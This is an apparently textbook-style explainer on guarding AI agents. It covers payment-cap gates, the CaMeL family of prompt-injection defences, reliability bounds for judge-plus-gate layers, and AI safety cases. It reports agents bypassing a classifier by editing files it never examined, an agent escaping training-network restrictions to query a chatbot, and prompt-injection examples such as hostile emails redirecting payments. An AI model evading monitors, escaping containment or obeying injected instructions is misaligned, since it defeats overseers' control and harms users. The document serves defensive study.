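To enforce the daily cap and the revocation rule on the email and payments assistant, the gate needs only one running total for each recipient and day, and one flag that records whether the user has revoked access. With a cap of $1,000, a day might go like this:

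| Proposed action | Supplier's total so far | Access revoked? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the supplier $400 | $0 | No | Allow |
| Pay the supplier $400 | $400 | No | Allow |
| Pay the supplier $400 | $800 | No | Block |
| Pay the supplier $200 | $800 | No | Allow |
| Send a thank-you note | $1,000 | Yes | Block |

The proof that no total exceeds the cap also assumes that the gate finishes one decision before it starts the next. If it checked two $200 transfers at the same time when the total was $800, it might allow both.

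The rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is also a safety property, because any violation occurs at a particular email, but the gate needs a judge to identify which emails contain personal data. Ray's theorem takes the judge's answers as given and guarantees only that the gate applies the rule correctly to them. If the judge misses 10% of the emails that contain personal data, the gate will let through about 10% of the forbidden emails.

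A developer who needs certainty can enforce a stricter rule that blocks every email to an address that isn't on the approved list. This guarantees that no personal data reaches an unlisted address by email, but it also blocks harmless replies to new customers. Adding a judge would let most of the harmless emails through again, along with some that contain personal data.

### Checking a rule before relying on it

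A gate can correctly enforce a rule that never blocks anything. Suppose the revocation rule blocks all messages once the flag is set, but the developer forgot to write the step that sets it. The gate would then never block a message. Ray asked whether a program could detect such mistakes in advance by working out whether a set of rules can ever block anything.

For some kinds of rule, no program can do this in every case. Two counters are enough to make it impossible if the rules can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero. Such rules can imitate any computer program, so a general method for analysing them would also determine whether any program eventually stops, which no method can do for every program. The gate can still enforce these rules one action at a time.

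Ray also identified a class of rules that a program can always analyse. Their counters only go up, the rules compare each counter only with fixed numbers, and the counters for different recipients don't affect each other. These restrictions make the analysis possible. For a $1,000 cap in whole dollars, every total above the cap has the same consequences, so the program needs to consider only 1,002 values: 0 to 1,000, and "over". Because the recipients are independent, checking one covers them all. The analysis can still take a long time, but its memory use grows only polynomially with the length of the rules.

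This class includes spending caps, quotas, rules that require a login before access, and the revocation rule. It doesn't include a budget that refunds can top up, although a rule outside the class may still be analysable. The analysis would find the missing step in the revocation rule, but it wouldn't reveal that the developer had typed a cap of $10,000 instead of $1,000, because a $10,000 cap can also block transfers.

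### Separating the plan from untrusted data

The cap limits how much an attacker can steal, but it doesn't distinguish the user's instructions from an outsider's. A prompt injection could still cause a $900 transfer to a stranger. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by setting the agent's plan before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written.

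Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice the plumber sent. CaMeL handles the request in three parts:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program: find the plumber's email, extract the amount and account number, and make the transfer.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the two values.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the developer's policies.

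If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, that instruction never reaches the planning model, and the program has no step that forwards anything. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. Outside text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

The email could still contain a false account number. The program would then make the planned transfer to the wrong account without violating control-flow integrity. Preventing this requires a policy on the values themselves. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user. A similar rule for account numbers would block the false one, but it would also block the real one if the user had received it only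 by email.

The record of permitted readers offers another way to handle personal data. A policy can forbid the assistant to email anything derived from a private file to anyone not permitted to read that file. The gate can enforce this without detecting personal data, because it checks only where the text came from. The policy will sometimes block harmless text from a private file, and it may miss a customer's phone number that the user typed into the request.

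CaMeL prevents outsiders from hijacking the program's control flow, but it doesn't guarantee that the user authorised every action. The planning model is a language model, so it could misread "clean up my inbox" and write a program that deletes everything. Control-flow integrity would still hold, because the program came from trusted input.

### What the separation costs

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, with no attacks. CaMeL completed 49. Both CaMeL and their extension of it failed another 22 because the program didn't do what the user wanted, and both blocked 17 more for breaking a policy. The test didn't include a run without CaMeL, so it doesn't show how many of the failures CaMeL caused.

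Peters-Gill and colleagues did make that comparison, on a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Running CaMeL inside each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) would lead one to expect much smaller losses, since it describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent.

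CaMeL also uses more tokens. In a test with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

Much of the lost performance comes from planning before seeing the data. The planning model has to write code that extracts values from a tool's output before it has seen that output, so developers have to document the format in advance. Tasks that depend on what the agent finds are harder still. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and identified this dependence as the main limit. If the user doesn't describe the starting state, the planning model has to write branches for many possible states, and the number of branches grows exponentially.

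### Checking the whole plan

Unlike a stream of proposals, a complete program can be checked in full before anything runs. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a tool called a model checker to examine every possible path through them. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path, which the planning model can use to correct the program.

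This makes it possible to check some rules that Ray's gate can't enforce, such as a requirement that a security agent eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. A gate can check only the actions so far, but the checker can examine whether every path through the program contains the later step. The result covers only the program, so the ticket will stay open if the ticket system fails or a policy blocks the later step when the program runs.

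Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for a security agent, using one safe program and seven unsafe versions of it. CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe versions, while a simplified CaMeL rejected one. The researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test doesn't measure how often such violations occur.

CaMeLoT can't replace run-time checks, because some facts, such as who can currently read a shared file, are known only at run time. It could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. It also approximates loops by allowing for more paths than can occur, so it may reject some safe programs.

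### Guarantees that fail between agents

CaMeL's guarantee holds for one agent but can fail when several agents that each use CaMeL work together. Suppose an orchestrator asks a database agent for some records, has them summarised and asks a messaging agent to send the summary. The orchestrator's interpreter treats the summary as untrusted data. But the summary reaches the messaging agent as part of its instructions, which that agent's planning model treats as coming from its user.

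Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. If a system has at least two agents and any tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that the agents can return a tool's result and use one result in a later request.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks a request if any of its instructions depend on a tool's output. This restores the guarantee for the whole system but lowers task success by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

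They also ran 949 attacks against each of five models in each arrangement:

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The proof is a reason not to rely on CaMeL in each agent, even if these rates look good enough, because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. The zeros for GPT-5.5 without CaMeL come from testing alone, so they don't guarantee that a targeted attack would fail. Multi-CaMeL's zeros are backed by a proof, but it covers only which actions run. Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off the policies on data, so the proof doesn't rule out a planned payment going to a false account.

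### Permissions tied to one request

A grant gives the gate something exact to check, but the agent might change the action after approval or use the same approval twice. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, prevent both by tying each approval to one complete request. In their example, an agent wants to send an invoice to a manager for approval:

1. The agent proposes the email. A trusted gateway adds the identity of the caller and the session, which the agent can't choose.
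2. The gateway writes out every detail that determines the action, including the recipient and the version of the invoice, and computes a code from them with a secret key.
3. A policy engine approves or rejects the request with that code.
4. A separate program, the executor, recomputes the code from the request it is about to run. It sends the email only if the code matches and the approval is recent and unused.

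If the agent changes the recipient after step 3, the code changes and the approval no longer matches. The agent can't send the email itself, because only the executor has access to the email service.

The agent also never holds the full invoice. It gets a short summary and a reference number, which the executor exchanges for the real document when it sends the email. This is the same idea as the capabilities Hardy preferred for the compiler. The reference works only for a particular caller, session and set of destinations, and it expires.

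With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, SecureClaw reduced successful attacks from 198 of 629 to four, but it also reduced completed ordinary tasks from 68 of 97 to 59. The proof establishes only that the executor runs exactly what the policy approved, so it doesn't rule out successful attacks. As Ma and Schmid point out, a policy that is too coarse can approve an action on the wrong object or for the wrong person.

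Policy languages let developers write more precise rules. Progent, another system from 2025, has its own language for rules about which tools an agent may use and what values it may pass to them. For the plumber's invoice, a rule might allow the agent only to read email and make one transfer to the plumber. Ray notes that a program can analyse common rules of this kind in advance.

According to *AgentArmor* (2025), Progent generates a policy for each task from the user's request and updates it using the tools' responses. This saves the user from writing rules, but if a language model writes the policy, the gate guarantees only that actions fit that model's interpretation of the request. Updates based on tool responses may also let outside text influence the permissions. Hong and colleagues object that model-written task policies bring back the unreliability that fixed rules were supposed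 to remove.

### How much fixed rules can cover

In April 2026, Hong and colleagues measured how many written requirements fixed rules could enforce. They took existing policies for an airline agent and an in-car assistant, and used language models to write one for an agent that handles medical records. After setting aside statements that weren't requirements on the agent, they classified the rest:

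| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple checks. Most of these examined the values in a tool call, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five, all for medical records, needed rules about the order of actions or about where information may go.

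These benchmarks often relied on the model to follow even simple rules. The airline agent's instructions prohibited cancelling a flight that had already flown, but the cancellation tool didn't check whether it had.

Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the fixed rules. The violations below are the share of tasks in which the agent broke at least one enforceable requirement:

| Agent and model | Violations without rules | Task success without rules | Task success with rules |
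|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to make the medical agent break a requirement, violations rose to 62%, or 78% with a more basic set of tools. There were none with the rules in place, but this isn't an independent test, because the same checks both defined and blocked violations. The result also covers only the rules that Hong and colleagues implemented, which were 23 of the 34 for medical records.

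The results for task success are more informative, because the rules could have made the agents less useful. The gains for the in-car and medical agents are unlikely to be due to chance, although the medical agent did almost as well (64%) with the basic tools and no rules. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so its gains could be due to chance.

Ray's strict judge-based gate, by contrast, lowered task success. An exact check interferes only when the agent is about to break the check's rule. Hong and colleagues also had each check return an explanation, which they suggest helped agents correct their mistakes and finish the task.

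The remaining requirements concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A developer could block the compensation tools until the customer types the word "compensation". That rule is enforceable, but it would block compensation for a customer who asked for their money back and allow it for one who wrote "I don't want compensation".

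### What the proof leaves out

Even a correct proof about a gate leaves four ways for something to go wrong.

The policy may permit too much. The assistant's cap applies to each recipient separately, so a thief with ten accounts could take $10,000 a day without exceeding it. A grant to "manage jobs on the cluster" would cover cancelling a colleague's job, even if the person who wrote it didn't intend that.

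Someone may use a valid grant to do harm, as the supplier with the forged invoice did. An employee with permission to issue refunds can send them to a friend. The gate would correctly allow these actions, and a more careful proof of the same policy would not change that.

The gate may receive false information. Hong and colleagues' airline tool checks that a ticket belongs to the customer by comparing the ticket's owner with a customer number that the agent supplies. This proves that the named customer owns the ticket, but not that the named customer is the one asking. Ma and Schmid's gateway avoids this weakness because the gateway, not the agent, adds the caller's identity. But it still relies on the system that identified the caller, just as the daily cap relies on the clock.

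Finally, the agent may reach the same result without passing through the gate. Agents did this in Ji and colleagues' test by editing files that auto mode's classifier never examined. Replacing the classifier with a perfect check of every grant would not have stopped them. Ma and Schmid explicitly assume complete mediation, so anyone who installs their system has to find and close every other route to the email service.

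### Can harm be specified?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) makes a more ambitious proposal, which would extend proofs from permissions to harm. It would combine a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to that model. A payment gate needs only the amount, the recipient and the earlier transfers. A proof that a payment does no harm would also need a model that predicts what happens after the money arrives.

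The main objection is that nobody knows how to write the specification. Hong and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They originally planned to write exact policies for 20 specialised-agent benchmarks that lacked them, but found that the expected answers often conflicted. In one benchmark, the agent was supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead was worth pursuing, but was also supposed to answer a nearly identical question. Standards also differed between benchmarks. One required the agent always to ask before sharing private information, while in another, whether sharing was appropriate depended on the social setting.

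This shows only that the benchmarks had no agreed definition, not that none is possible. Exact rules seem easier to write for narrow tasks. Five of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents stated verifiable rules that applied across tasks, compared with none of the 55 for general-purpose agents.

The 74% figure doesn't resolve the objection either. Hong and colleagues took two of the three policies from benchmarks they selected for already stating verifiable rules, and asked models to write such rules for the third. The figure is also a share of written requirements, so it doesn't measure how much of the possible harm those requirements cover.

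Authorisation avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require a shared definition of harm. A hospital can require a named doctor's approval for every prescription without specifying which doses are dangerous. A gate can then guarantee that it releases no prescription without a recorded approval, but the doctor still has to judge whether the dose is safe.

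## How can proof and measurement be combined in one claim?

A developer who runs a judge alongside an exact gate has a measured miss rate for the judge and a possibly mistaken proof about the gate. Assessors of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a similar mix of evidence in the early 1990s, and their problem led to a method for combining both kinds into one number.

### The two channels at Sizewell B

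Sizewell B's protection system has two channels, and either one can shut the reactor down in an emergency. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement allowed the software to fail in at most one emergency in 1,000.

The secondary channel is hard-wired, does much less than the primary channel and needs no software. It is simple enough that it might have no design faults. A regulator would probably not accept this as certain but might accept it as very likely.

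Littlewood and Rushby showed how to use such a probability. They call a channel of this kind "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety. They leave out hardware breakdowns, which engineers can estimate separately. A channel with a valid proof may still be imperfect because the specification could be wrong.

### Why these two numbers can be multiplied

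Let pA be the probability that the first channel, A, fails in a randomly chosen emergency. Let pB be the probability that the second channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one possible emergency. The bound takes three steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
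3. B is either perfect or imperfect whichever emergency occurs, so A's failure in one emergency is no evidence about which it is. The two probabilities therefore multiply.

probability of system failure ≤ pA × pB

If A fails in one emergency in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000. A hypothetical set of 100 copies of the plant shows why. A separate team builds each plant's B channel by the same process, and one of the 100 channels has a fault. Each plant faces the same 1,000 emergencies, and A fails in one of them. That makes 100,000 combinations of plant and emergency. A fails in 100 of these, and B is faulty in only one of those 100.

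Suppose instead that every B channel fails in 1% of emergencies, which is ten of the 1,000. The emergency in which A fails may well be one of those ten, because emergencies that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. If it is, all 100 plants would fail in it, and the failure rate would be 1 in 1,000. A's failure is evidence that the emergency is hard, which makes B more likely to fail too, but it is not evidence that B contains a fault.

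The bound of 1 in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the system never fails, and a 1% chance that it fails in up to one emergency in 1,000. Operating for a long time doesn't average these out, because the plant has the same B channel throughout.

### Doubts that affect both channels

The third step treats pA and pB as known, but an assessor has to estimate them, and one discovery can change both estimates. If A fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make a fault in B more likely.

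Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the engineers understood the requirements well or badly:

| | pA | pB | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood well | 0.5 in 1,000 | 0.5 in 100 | 0.25 in 100,000 |
| Understood badly | 1.5 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 100 | 2.25 in 100,000 |
| Average | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.25 in 100,000 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 1 in 100,000, which is too low.

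Littlewood and Rushby handle this with a third parameter, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. They assume that the system always fails if there is such a fault. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's estimates for the two channels if they have no common fault. With C at 1 in 100,000 and the earlier figures for the channels, the total is about 2 in 100,000.

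C soon becomes the limiting factor. If better engineering reduced PA and PB to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby took their value for C from British nuclear practice, where the recommended limit for claims about common faults is 1 in 100,000. They thought smaller values might be justified but wanted C to be large enough to allow for any remaining dependence between the assessor's estimates.

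Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, avoids C. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is also below that, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The rule holds even if the doubts are related, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong can't exceed 5% plus 10%. But it sets no limit on how often the system fails if a claim is wrong.

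### A judge and a gate

Suppose the email assistant has a judge that looks for personal data and a gate that blocks every email to an address not on the approved list. Either can block an email on its own. The judge misses 11% of forbidden emails, and reviewers estimate a 5% chance that the gate has a flaw that lets forbidden emails through. The bound on the chance that a forbidden email gets past both is 0.11 × 0.05 = 0.55%.

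For 1,000 forbidden emails, this means an average of at most 5.5 misses. That average reflects a 95% chance that none gets through and a 5% chance that up to about 110 do. If the reviewers also assign a 1% chance to a fault common to both layers, the bound rises to about 1.5%, and most of it comes from that fault.

The 5% is a judgement, and Littlewood and Rushby admitted that nobody had experience estimating probabilities of imperfection. They expected the evidence for such an estimate to include a formal specification, a proof that the program meets it, and tests that found no failures. For a simple, thoroughly checked channel, they considered values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible.

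Testing reduces the 5% probability of a flaw only if the flaw would cause failures often enough to show up in the tests. If a flawed gate would fail at least one test in 100, then 300 tests without a failure reduce the probability from 5% to about 0.3%. If the flaw affects only one case in 100,000, the same tests leave the probability at almost 5%.

### Does the bound hold for AI agents?

The gate has to cover the same harm as the judge. Even a perfect gate wouldn't protect personal data if it enforced only the daily payment cap, so the miss rate for forbidden emails would stay at 11%. Coverage can also be partial. Suppose that a fifth of leaks happen through file uploads, which the judge checks but the gate doesn't control. If the judge misses 11% of those too, the bound for all leaks is 0.8 × 0.55% + 0.2 × 11%, or about 2.6%, most of it from uploads.

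Each layer must also be able to stop the action on its own. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped in flight because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfers gave the right commands but could not transmit them. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning system ignored that computer's low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby treat this as essentially a common fault. An AI stack would have a similar weakness if it acted on the gate's block only when the judge had also flagged the action.

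The gate's specification must also be right. In 1997, an automatic monitor on an Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but the specification was a poor way to detect faulty data.

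Littlewood and Rushby argue that how well such a property matches the real event is a matter of reliability, because the match is better in some cases than in others. A gate that relies on a judge to detect personal data therefore isn't "possibly perfect", even if a proof covers everything the gate does with the judge's answer. A gate that checks an address against a list can be possibly perfect if the rule it has to enforce is about addresses.

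#### An adversary changes the judge's miss rate

Littlewood and Rushby require test cases to occur with the same probabilities as in real operation. This is reasonable for a reactor, because nobody designs emergencies to defeat its protection system. An adaptive attacker breaks this condition by choosing emails that the judge misses. If the attacker finds a wording that the judge misses 100% of the time, the bound rises from 0.55% to 5%.

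The 5% figure still holds against attackers because a perfect gate blocks every forbidden email, including ones written to defeat it. But it is now the probability that the gate has a flaw, not the share of attacks that succeed, and an attacker who finds the flaw might succeed every time. A cautious developer making a claim about attackers would therefore assume the judge blocks nothing and rely on the evidence for the gate.

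The condition can also fail without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new evaluations and safeguards.

#### Why a list of patterns isn't possibly perfect

A rule layer that is known to miss bad actions doesn't improve the bound when used as channel B, though it seems a natural choice because it gives the same answer every time and people can read its rules. The 174 patterns that Yang tested missed 13.4% of the bad actions, so the probability that this layer is imperfect is 100%, and the bound equals the judge's own miss rate.

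Littlewood and Rushby say that one failure in the final assessment destroys a claim of perfection, and that the developer must then replace the whole channel. Adding a pattern for each missed action doesn't meet that standard. Patterns miss harmful actions because they describe a command's text rather than its effect, and many different commands can delete the same database. On risky code from another team, the rule layer missed 431 of 558 cases, counting referrals to a human as misses.

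### Safety cases

The bound depends on several claims that need different evidence, and a safety case sets out how they fit together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The case starts with a claim, usually about how often some harmful event may happen, and uses an argument to connect that claim to evidence.

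A short safety case for the assistant might claim that, when no attacker is involved, the expected share of forbidden emails that get out is at most 2%. It would rest on three smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The judge misses at most 11% of forbidden emails | Tests on emails that resemble those in real use |
| The chance of a relevant flaw in the gate is at most 5% | A proof, a review of the code and clean tests |
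| The chance of a fault common to both is at most 1% | A review of the requirements and a search for ways around both layers |

The argument is Littlewood and Rushby's formula, which turns these figures into a bound of about 1.5%. A critic can challenge the evidence, for example by finding kinds of forbidden email that the tests didn't cover. A critic can also accept all the evidence and challenge the argument, perhaps by showing that the agent can send the same data in a calendar invitation, which neither layer checks.

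*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In January 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *A sketch of an AI control safety case*. It concerns a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive information. The evidence comes from a test in which a red team, people who play the attacker, deliberately builds models that try to leak data past the safeguards. The sketch asks the developer to support three claims:

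- The red team got the models to attack about as well as they could.
- The safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test.
- The developer's prediction from the test results to real use is cautious.

This states the assumption about the judge's miss rate explicitly and requires evidence for it. The second claim may be the hardest to support, because real tasks can differ from the test in ways nobody anticipated, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

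#### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making training safer. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the behaviour that scores well. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the technical measures fall into three groups:

- **Alignment:** developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
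- **Containment:** developers should attack their own isolated training environments, using partly trained versions of their most advanced models, and close any gaps they find.
- **Monitoring:** a live system should detect harmful actions, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

The guidelines also call for staff to imagine how the training run could go wrong and write down their objections in advance, and for senior leaders to approve the run. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says the complexity of AI models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company.

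The comparison with nuclear power is even less favourable if the second channel must be possibly perfect. Sizewell B's secondary channel is simple because it does very little. By contrast, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes containment with sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers around a model in training. In September, an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI has strengthened its systems since July, but a claim of perfection after such a failure would need a new design and a new assessment.

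OpenAI reported in a November post that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also argued that several layers reduce dependence on any one, although a numerical claim would need evidence of how often they fail together. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI went further on 30 November and proposed that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems.

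In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the September guidelines but doubted that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because they rely on listing risks. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, a risk that nobody listed belongs in C, and more evidence about the listed risks doesn't reduce it. thezvi also wanted an attempt by a model to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

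People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports criticism from David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks and has since left. He thinks the company's approach of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear is no longer enough. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

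### Which evidence removes which doubt

More testing of the judge does nothing for a doubt about the gate's specification, so a developer needs to match each piece of evidence to a particular doubt:

| Doubt | Evidence | Figure it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Several judges may miss the same cases | Joint misses on held-out cases | Judges' miss rate |
| The judge in use may differ from the one tested | Exact model version, recorded for every call | Judges' miss rate |
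| Someone may write cases to defeat the judges | Adaptive testing by outsiders | Judges' miss rate under attack |
| An action may avoid the gate | Proof of complete mediation | Chance of a flaw in the gate, or C |
| The rule may not match what its owner meant | Independent review of the specification | Chance of a flaw in the gate, and C |
| The tests may leave out some kinds of harm | Incident reports | All of them |

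#### Evidence about the judges

A developer with several judges can treat them as a single channel A, which fails only when every judge misses. The developer then needs their joint miss rate on held-out cases, which nobody used to build or tune the judges. Haiku and Opus both missed the same 5.2% of Yang's bad actions, so adding a gate with a 5% chance of a flaw would give a bound of 0.26%. Multiplying the two judges' separate miss rates instead of using their joint rate would give about 0.055%, nearly five times too low.

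These figures apply only to the models that Yang tested as judges, and it can be hard to establish which models those were. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each call. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the bad actions in the cloud collection and 32% in another, so comparing Opus's miss rates across the two would partly have compared different models.

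A developer needs to record the judge's instructions and settings as well as its version, and to test the judge as it will run. Opus 4.8 missed 48 of the 560 bad actions in one set of results and 72 in another, which Yang had collected with different instructions and batch sizes.

Outside testers can look for weaknesses that the developer overlooked or had little incentive to find. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts. One of them, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months to test four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer:

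- Training didn't reward subversion.
- Strong tests don't provoke it.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim is specific enough for the testers to find a counterexample. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomed the choice of testers but argued that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Limited access matters most when testers find nothing, because readers then need to know how thoroughly the testers could search.

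#### Evidence about the gate

A proof of complete mediation rules out any action bypassing the gate, as edits to project files bypassed auto mode's classifier. A route that bypasses the gate but not the judge counts as a flaw in the gate, while one that bypasses both belongs in C because both layers fail together.

The proof is easier if only the gate can carry out the action. If the gate alone holds the password to the email service, the developer has to show that the agent can't obtain the password or use another service. Testing can help find routes around the gate that the proof overlooked. For example, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its training systems. A route may still exist even if every attempt fails.

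The specification needs reviewers who didn't write it, because the author may repeat a misunderstanding when checking it. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the gate's rules from the safety case for the whole system, since the detailed requirements for one component are often wrong. For the A340, that would have meant checking how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight. For the assistant, a reviewer who started from the possible loss might add a cap on the day's total, alongside the cap on each recipient.

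#### Evidence from real use

Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new evaluations and found that improving on them led to safer behaviour in real use. Reports from several companies would cover more situations, but only if they count incidents in the same way. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's proposal for international standards that could include common severity levels and reporting thresholds.

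Recording the attempts that a safeguard stopped, as thezvi suggests, would also show how well each layer performs on real cases. Suppose the assistant runs both layers on every email, and reviewers find that 200 emails the gate blocked in a month contained personal data. If the judge allowed 40 of them, its miss rate on those emails was 20%, not 11%, and the bound should rise from 0.55% to 1%.

The records can also refute the claim about the gate. If the judge catches even one forbidden email that the gate would have allowed, the gate has a flaw and the 5% becomes 100%. The developer can then claim only the judge's miss rate until a new gate passes its own assessment.
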